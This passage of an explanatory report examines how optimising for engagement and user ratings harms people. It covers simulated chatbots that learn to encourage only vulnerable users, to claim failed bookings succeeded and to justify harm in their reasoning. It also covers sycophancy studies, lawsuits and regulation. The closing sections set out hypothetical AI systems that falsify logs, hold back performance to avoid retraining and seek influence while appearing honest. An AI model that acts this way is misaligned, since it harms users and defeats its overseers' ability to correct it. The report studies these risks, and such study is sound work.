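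In these tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible in the therapy setting, because many people with a gambling problem would rate honest advice more highly. So the researchers made only some users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

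An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the score. Of 100 gamblers, 98 rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 3, and the other two rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the two vulnerable users | 8.02 |

A company watching the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests might miss the harm too. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no worse than the original model.

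The chatbot has to recognise vulnerable users, and in the main experiment it saw a short profile of each user that described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist. That made the task rather easy, but the researchers also tested harder versions in which half of the users were vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot could tell who was vulnerable only from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

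### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to nudge users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such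 weather. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but they might never realise the chatbot had talked them out of a trip because of a software error.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Still, a developer checking this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

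### What simulated feedback leaves open

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm if some users reward it, but it can't show how many real users would, because the researchers set that proportion when they instructed the models playing the users. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take harmful advice always have a good experience, which raises their later ratings.

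The training was also simpler than the training companies use. Ratings were the only reward, whereas OpenAI combines them with signals for accuracy and safety. Those signals would probably have prevented the advice on stealing medication, though they didn't prevent milder harm in April 2025. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on short conversations.

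Some evidence from people supports this. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators, although the stakes were lower. They also argue that it's enough for a small minority of users to reward harmful answers. Some people would surely do so, if only because they rate an answer before its consequences occur. But the smallest share the researchers report testing is 2%, and a real minority may be much smaller and harder to identify.

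### Flattering advice and the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models from seven developers several thousand requests for personal advice. Among the answers that took a clear position, they counted how many endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Human advisers did so in 39% of cases. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The human advisers were newspaper-style columnists and people who wrote top-voted replies on the forum Reddit, and they may be franker than most people's friends.

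The models also judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This figure is harder to interpret because the sample included only posts that the community had condemned, so every mistake counted as agreement with the user. Random guessing would have produced about the same figure.

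In a third set, the user described deceiving someone, breaking the law or doing something else harmful, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The models rarely said outright that the user was right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

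Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half of the participants got replies that supported their side, and the rest were told they were wrong. The table compares the first group with the second.

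| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's author described as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. These effects did not depend on whether the reply was warm or neutral, or on whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. People who received support rated the answers more highly and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, by 13% in the live chat. They called the sycophantic chatbot objective about as often as others called the critical one objective.

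The comparison group makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the gap may therefore come from people feeling guilty after a scolding. They may also have preferred the other chatbot because it didn't condemn them, and might have liked a balanced one just as much. Cheng and colleagues report that they had no neutral group because people often took neutral answers as support.

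It also isn't always bad to be less willing to apologise. In the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence, because the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. All of these measurements were taken straight after one reply or conversation, so they don't show whether anyone damaged a friendship or returned to the chatbot, though the finding fits what OpenAI's employees said about HH.

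### Heavy use and dependence

Sycophancy could harm people more if they talk to a chatbot every day for months. The longest experiment on this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lasted four weeks. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

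On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year or the holidays may have caused these changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for where they started on these measures. But people chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Researchers would have to randomise use to find out, as the Facebook deactivation studies did.

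The researchers did randomise the design of the chatbot. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Speaking may take longer than typing and reading, which could explain the gap between voice and text but not the gap between the two voices. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. So the most engaging version was not the most harmful in this study. However, the design affected how long people used ChatGPT, which makes comparisons at the same amount of use less reliable than a simple randomised comparison.

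The study barely covers companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. According to Fang and colleagues, people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Participants who had used such apps before were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end, perhaps because people who become attached easily are more likely to try them. Fang and colleagues cite research on one such app, Replika, in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to look after. An app that fosters this feeling gives people a reason not to leave, and could go further by having the chatbot object when they say goodbye. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested such messages.

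Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They suggest that this training may have contributed. But there are few such cases, and these platforms also attract people looking for emotional support.

OpenAI staff had disagreed about this risk in 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology. Some argued that the arrangement was dangerous for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

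### How many users are affected?

The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Five wrongful death claims had reached the courts by November 2025. In some of these conversations, the chatbot supported beliefs that no existing post in a feed would have supported. For example, it told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn security agencies.

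Such cases can't show how common the problem is. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Some people would have psychosis or mania in any given week even without using a chatbot, and people in a manic state may write to one more than usual. The estimates also date from after OpenAI introduced a less sycophantic model, so they don't measure the effect of the spring updates.

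The figures may also be inaccurate, because such rare symptoms are difficult to detect. If only 0.02% of users actually had them, and OpenAI's method found all of those users but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, it would report 0.07%. About five in seven of the people it counted would be healthy. The method could also miss many people who are ill but don't show it in what they type. Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range includes everyone who might be susceptible, and most of them may never have trouble with a chatbot.

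OpenAI's A/B test in April had randomly given some users HH and others a different version, so the company could have tested whether HH made signs of psychosis or mania more common. If the normal rate was 0.07%, about 34,000 users per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (our calculation). But at that time the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

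### Changes since April 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and an October update was meant to help it recognise people in distress. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That gap is serious because many of the people in the newspaper's cases had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. The MIT researchers also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but less good at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

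ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would relax some restrictions. Users can now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid". This helps people who want frankness, but it also lets people who are vulnerable to flattery choose a more flattering chatbot.

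The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who saw the message. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Like session length on a feed, that number can rise whether ChatGPT becomes more useful or just more flattering.

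It is unclear how sycophantic the chatbots of late 2026 are. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025. One was GPT-5, but most were older, and companies have since released several new generations. The results appeared in a journal only in March 2026, so even recent reports of widespread sycophancy may describe models that few people still use.

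## What reduces the harm, and what does it cost?

Companies can reduce these harms at any stage of the optimisation loop, from choosing what to optimise to deciding what to release. Courts and governments can give companies a reason to do so when they have none. Most remedies reduce engagement somewhat, though a few that researchers have tested reduce it very little.

### Changing the target

One remedy is to rank items by what people say they value, for instance by giving predicted survey answers a large weight. In the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences made the feed less angry, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. The method also relies on few survey answers, so its predictions are probably worst for people with unusual tastes.

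Buttons are an easier way to ask users what they want. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, believes that its feed gives more weight to viewing time, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Someone with an eating disorder might press the button on several weight-loss videos but still watch others to the end, and the feed would keep showing them. In November 2026, the Commission called on TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This would probably shorten sessions. It might also lead the feed to show more videos that provoke anger, because TikTok could still use comments, and people often comment when they are angry.

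A company can also keep its metric but limit how far other things may fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender shows what this costs. It trades off advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D), whose squares can't add up to more than 100, and its designers maximise A + B. We calculated where it would end up with different limits:

| Limits | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility without revenue (B + C + D) |
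|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| D at least 5 | 6.12, 6.12, 0, 5 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| C and D at least 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 15 |

Protecting well-being lowers the proxy by 13% and makes users much better off, but diversity still falls to zero because nothing limits how far it can fall. Protecting both lowers the proxy by 29%. A real company would also have to measure diversity and well-being well enough to notice when they fall.

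Platforms can instead optimise for approval across opposed groups, which researchers often call bridging. In an invented example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of a post that mocks a Republican senator, while 40% of each approve of a post about road repairs. The mocking post has the higher average approval, at 45% against 40%. If the platform ranks posts by their approval in the group that likes them less, the road repairs post comes first, at 40% against 10%. X uses a similar principle to decide which user-written corrections to show under posts. One of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added posts that supporters of both parties would probably value, and polarisation fell slightly across the five.

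Bridging does not address compulsive use, since people on both sides may stay up late watching the same videos. It also gives low rankings to posts that matter a great deal to one group and little to the other, such as news of a threat to a minority.

### Optimising less

Unlike setting limits, staying close to a product that people already know to be reasonably good also protects things nobody has listed. A common method is to penalise moving away from the starting point. This worked no better than stopping the optimisation early in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a similar penalty reduced engagement by 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

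The penalty discourages a system from moving away from its starting point, so it works less well when that starting point already serves users badly. A feed that engineers have tuned for engagement for ten years is therefore a poor starting point. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it restored an earlier version of ChatGPT that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic.

A company can also choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), a system starts with a pool of acceptable options, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, such as the top tenth, and picks one of these at random. With a tenth, no option is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random pick from the whole pool. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of a random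 pick, however wrong the proxy is.

Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts to choose from. The proxy score exactly equals the value to the user for 999 of them, and those values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining post is a scam that scores 20 on the proxy but has a value of −100 to the user.

| How the feed picks a post | Average proxy score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The top post | 20 | −100 |
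| At random from the top 1% | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| At random from the top 50% | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| At random from all posts | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The best fraction here is about 15%, but a company could work this out only if it knew how common and how harmful the scams were. Scams also have to be fairly rare in the pool. If 50 of the 1,000 posts were scams, they would make up half of the top tenth, and a random pick from that tenth would have an average value of −45, compared with −0.25 for a random pick from the whole pool. Producers who game the ranking could easily add that many scams.

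Even with a clean pool, small risks add up over a long session. When the feed picks from the top tenth, the scam has a 1% chance of appearing each time, so someone who sees 100 posts chosen this way has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A/B testing could also undo quantilisation. The average proxy score in the table rises as the fraction shrinks, so a company that set the fraction by testing for engagement would end up showing the top post again.

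### Changing how companies decide what to release

Long-term control groups, such as Facebook's holdouts, are one of the cheaper remedies. Suppose a company makes 100 changes, each of which lowers users' well-being by 0.2%, and its tests can detect only falls of 1% or more. Every change passes, but together they lower well-being by 18%. The company would detect this fall if it surveyed both the control group and everyone else. If the same changes raised engagement by 10% in total, the company would lose only about 0.1% of its engagement by keeping 1% of users in the control group. Finding out which changes to reverse would cost more.

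A company can also revise its metric regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on revised proxies supports this, but only if the company revises the metric faster than its product changes people's lives. YouTube lost a fifth of its views when it moved from clicks to watch time, so a revision can set a company back even when the new metric is better. The larger obstacle is probably that the people who would have to call for a revision may have come to treat the old metric as the goal. A company could partly get around this by having each metric expire on a set date unless a separate team has rechecked it against user surveys.

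A launch veto lets testers stop a release when something seems wrong, even if the metrics look good. OpenAI promised something similar after releasing its April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts.

The main drawback of letting testers veto updates is false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 200 updates are harmful, and that testers object to 8 of these and to 19 of the 190 harmless ones. They would catch most of the harmful updates, but about 70% of their objections would be mistaken. Managers who noticed this would be tempted to overrule them, particularly when a rival was gaining users. It may work better if an objection leads to a longer test instead of ending the update, since this would only delay the 19 harmless updates. The testers' pay also shouldn't depend on the launch.

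### Giving users more control

Many remedies leave the ranking alone and give people ways to limit its effects, but they often fail because few people use them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. Even if switching raised each of these people's well-being by one standard deviation, the average over all users would rise by only 0.002 standard deviations. Most people may prefer the personalised feed, or they may never have found the setting.

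Defaults reach far more people. Turning autoplay off for everyone, for example, gives people a moment to decide after each video. Prompts to take a break work similarly. In one example from the Kleinberg model, people watch ten items in a session, five out of interest and five on impulse, and gain nothing overall. If a prompt reached them three items after their interest ended, and they always took the chance to leave, they would watch only about two items on impulse. Their utility would rise from 0 to 2.9, and sessions would be 29% shorter (our arithmetic). In practice, many people would learn to dismiss the prompt without thinking.

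Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that letting people set their own limits reduces use. But people who underestimate their self-control problems are the least likely to set them.

Of the changes researchers have tested on real platforms, the chronological feed reduced engagement the most and has the least evidence of a benefit. More targeted changes had little effect on engagement. Moving hostile political posts down X's feed made people less angry while they scrolled, without detectably reducing how much they used the platform. The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day per user. That is roughly 1% of the time people in the 2020 deactivation study had been spending there, although the two studies covered different people and devices.

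*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 1% drop in time spent would cost Meta about $2 billion a year. This helps explain why a company might reject even a remedy that reduces time spent only slightly, unless something else makes the harm expensive for the company.

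### Lawsuits over addictive design

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from lawsuits. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have started to challenge the design of the apps instead. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley argued that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had hooked her on YouTube and Instagram as a child. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that Section 230 doesn't automatically protect companies from claims about design (Thubron, *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial, finds Meta liable*).

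In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and found that they had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had said after the trial that they would appeal.

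Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about what the company takes in every 11 minutes. The larger financial risk comes from the number of similar cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion (our arithmetic). But no other jury in the Los Angeles proceedings had reached a verdict by early November. In the test cases that followed, the companies settled or the plaintiffs withdrew, and the last defendant, Snap, settled two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Settling also kept executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

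A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its apps were for children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, most of it for treating young people. He ruled that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers.

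This is close to a legal finding that optimising a proxy caused the harm. But the judge did not order Meta to change its ranking, because that would probably have violated the right to free speech and Section 230, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He instead ordered limits on teenagers' use and notifications, among other measures. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, according to Education Week's *Court Orders Social Media Giant Meta to Pay $567M* (2026), so the combined $942 million is roughly six days' profit. Meta said it would appeal.

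### The settlement with the states

A larger case opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, when four states took Meta to trial over harm to children. It ended within ten days. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay 51 attorneys general at least $12 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) lists the main changes:

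- Teenagers get at most two hours a day on the two apps combined, and none between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it.
- The apps silence most notifications at night and during school hours.
- A prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- The apps hide like counts by default.
- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and switch to a chronological feed.

Most of these measures change when and for how long teenagers use the apps. Jennifer King of Stanford University notes in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. A teenager who keeps the default feed, which ranks for engagement, can still spend two hours a day on it. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data, which could help show whether the limits work. However, Meta must draw up a plan only if the auditor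 finds a serious weakness, and the public will probably never see the reports.

The time limit's effect also depends on what teenagers do instead. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but in the deactivation study, adults who left Instagram did spend all the time they saved on other apps.

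Meta will pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules and payments. Its own limits would then tighten to one hour a day, according to ΑΝΑΤΟΛΗ's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. A company that shortens sessions on its own may lose users to its rivals, and an industry-wide rule would solve that problem. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. She also warns that such deals let governments achieve through private agreements what the constitution would stop them from requiring by law, and that users have no real chance to challenge the terms. In a similar deal in September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared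 with Meta's.

The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. They are also mostly fixed, so Meta won't pay less if its apps become better for teenagers. The settlement therefore gives Meta a reason to follow the listed rules and avoid further lawsuits, but little reason to look for harms the rules don't mention.

### Regulators and chatbots

European regulators have come closer to addressing the ranking itself. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its infinite scroll, broke the Digital Services Act. It reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook in July, citing autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as well, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). An official told mitk.am that the November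 finding on TikTok's use of viewing time was the first to address engagement-based recommendation directly.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to earn $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), so its fine could reach about $11 billion. That would probably exceed the profit from somewhat longer sessions. But all three findings are preliminary, TikTok rejects those against it, and the Commission has never fined it under this law.

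Rules for companion chatbots are newer. California passed a law in 2025 that requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. These reminders may interrupt a long session, but they don't make the chatbot's answers less flattering. Biedscheid's order in New Mexico requires Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors.

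The Los Angeles verdict may also affect chatbot companies. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, an opinion piece, argues that lawyers will use the same theory of addictive design against them. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, and its partner Google have settled two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths without admitting liability. Section 230 would probably protect chatbot companies less than it protects social networks, since a chatbot's answers aren't posts by other users.

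### Does the science support the verdicts?

Critics such as Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argue that the lawsuits treat social media as addictive when the science doesn't support this. Masnick draws on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who explains that psychologists disagree about whether any behaviour apart from gambling and drug use can be an addiction, and that no clear test exists. Sceptical researchers point out that studies rely on self-reports, that others haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users function normally unless they had problems before. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority.

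Masnick concludes that broad bans and lawsuits won't help that small group and will hurt the many young people who benefit from social media. He also objects that plaintiffs have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. This second objection has some force because a recommendation is partly a decision about what to publish, although autoplay is clearly a design feature.

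Other researchers reply that compulsive use shares important features with addiction, such as loss of control, symptoms like withdrawal, and carrying on despite harm. The verdict doesn't depend on whether such use is called addiction, because the jury had to decide whether the companies were careless and whether this harmed Kaley. A company can be careless towards a small minority of its users even if the product does most people no harm. Nesi herself says that keeping the word "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

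As its critics say, the verdict doesn't show that social media addicts children in general. The plaintiff in an American civil case has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. The jurors couldn't know how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, and the defence blamed family turmoil and other causes outside the apps. Even if the jury was right about her, she isn't a random user, since people sue when something has gone badly wrong. Her case would look the same whether one heavy user in ten suffered as she did or only one in 10,000. Experiments on large groups are much better evidence of how common the harm is, though they can easily miss harm to a small number of users.

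A trial is better at establishing what a company knew, because lawyers can obtain internal documents and question executives under oath. The jury concluded that Meta and YouTube knew their apps could harm minors and didn't adequately warn them. If the jury was right, better measures of welfare alone would not have protected Kaley, because the companies already knew of the danger and lacked a strong enough reason to act on it.

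## How do these harms differ from those of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal?

In every case so far, people at a company chose the metric and could have replaced it. When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its feed followed the new formula. Many AI researchers worry about a different failure, in which an AI system pursues a goal nobody chose for it and may act to stop people from changing that goal.

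### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Misaligned goal-pursuit occurs when a capable AI system plans and acts towards a goal its developers did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers possible definitions of "capable" and "planning". A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and carries them out.

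Saying that a system has a goal means roughly that it chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a certain outcome, and looks for another route if somebody blocks the first. It doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to reduce customer complaints. If the agent misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong customer, it has made a mistake, but it isn't pursuing the wrong goal. If the company tells the agent to threaten anyone who complains, the goal is bad but intended. The agent would be pursuing the wrong goal if it predicted that disabling the complaint form would reduce complaints, disabled it, and falsified the log so that engineers wouldn't repair it.

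An ordinary video recommender doesn't meet this definition, even if it keeps people watching late into the night. It ranks videos by the target the company chose, and the harm comes from that choice. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in training or testing without doing the intended task, can happen with or without this kind of planning.

### Six points of comparison

| | Proxy harms from a feed or chatbot | Misaligned goal-pursuit |
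|---|---|---|
| Where the target sits | In a metric that the company can read | In the system's own plans, which may be hard to read |
| Model of its overseers | Predicts users, but not the engineers | May predict how developers will test it and respond |
| Changing the target | The system follows the new target | The system may have a reason to hide or resist |
| Growth with capability | Pushes the metric further, within the limits of users' time and patience | Gains new options, including ways to evade control |
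| Spread over people | Small for most users, severe for a few | Possibly severe for everyone, including non-users |
| Reversibility | The company can restore an old version, though some effects remain | Possibly none |

Facebook's staff could look up how many points a comment earned, but nobody can look up the goal of a large AI model, because developers don't write one into it. They choose reward signals, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. A model that aims at what the developers wanted may score well, but so may one that aims at something else and pursues a high score as a means to it. Developers therefore can't tell which kind of model they have just from knowing the reward signal.

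A ranker predicts what users will do, but it normally has no information about the engineer who may change its weights, so it can't act to prevent the change. Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings are a little closer to being able to do this, because the users who rate their answers also help to oversee them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to identify which users would reward bad advice. A capable planner could make similar predictions about its developers and behave well only while they were testing it.

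An invented example shows why such a system might resist correction. An AI system that handles a company's purchasing has the goal of placing as many orders as possible, although the company wants only useful ones. If it orders as fast as it can, it places 1,000 orders on the first day, and the company notices and retrains it, after which it places 600 a day. If it holds back to 800 a day, nobody notices. Over 100 days, ordering at full speed yields 60,400 orders, while holding back yields 80,000. A system that maximises only the current day's orders will place 1,000 and expose the problem, but one that plans over 100 days will hold back, and the company won't learn that anything is wrong.

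This example assumes that the system takes later days into account, foresees the retraining and can judge what the company will notice. If it lacked any of these abilities, it would have no reason to hold back or wouldn't know how to. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies, by contrast, the designer can revise the proxy or switch the system off, and the system does nothing to prevent this.

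The harm a ranker does to its users has a rough upper limit, because people have only 24 hours in a day and some leave when a product gets bad enough. A planner that becomes more capable can do new things. For example, it might become persuasive enough to talk an engineer out of switching it off, or skilled enough at programming to copy itself to another company's computers.

Proxy harms also have no direct effect on many people. Someone who never opens Instagram is affected only through what the app does to politics or to their friends. If a capable system took control of power grids or armed forces, nobody could opt out of the effects.

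Proxy harms are not always reversible. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring a model does not undo lost sleep or the deaths of people after a crisis that involved ChatGPT. On X, people who switched off the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on. Still, people can switch off or retrain the system first, then deal with the harm it has done. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal would be harder to switch off or retrain if it resisted.

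### Two ways of losing control

The comparison so far suggests that proxy harms are the milder problem. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt that they will stay mild. He describes two ways people could lose control over the future, both different from the popular image of a powerful, malicious AI suddenly seizing control.

In the gradual version, people get more and more of what they can measure. Christiano's first example is persuading Bob to vote for Alice, which someone can do by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. The same difference exists between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising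 people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than the goals they stand in for. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through huge numbers of strategies for the one that scores best. In his scenario, companies would still serve customers as measured by profit, but they would eventually make that profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures and pressing people not to complain. Laws would seem to address problems while making the problems harder to see.

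The loss of control in this story comes from many systems that each pursue a simple target. For a while, people notice the failures and repair the proxies, much as YouTube moved from clicks to watch time. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs themselves, so they use trial and error for this too, again with a measurable target. Eventually, millions of optimisers resist any large attempt to fix the problem.

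The sudden version concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out an enormous number of policies, or rules for behaviour, and keeps those that score well. A policy that understands the world in detail and seeks influence will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Developers who select for systems that seem honest and helpful therefore also select for influence-seeking systems that are good at seeming honest and helpful.

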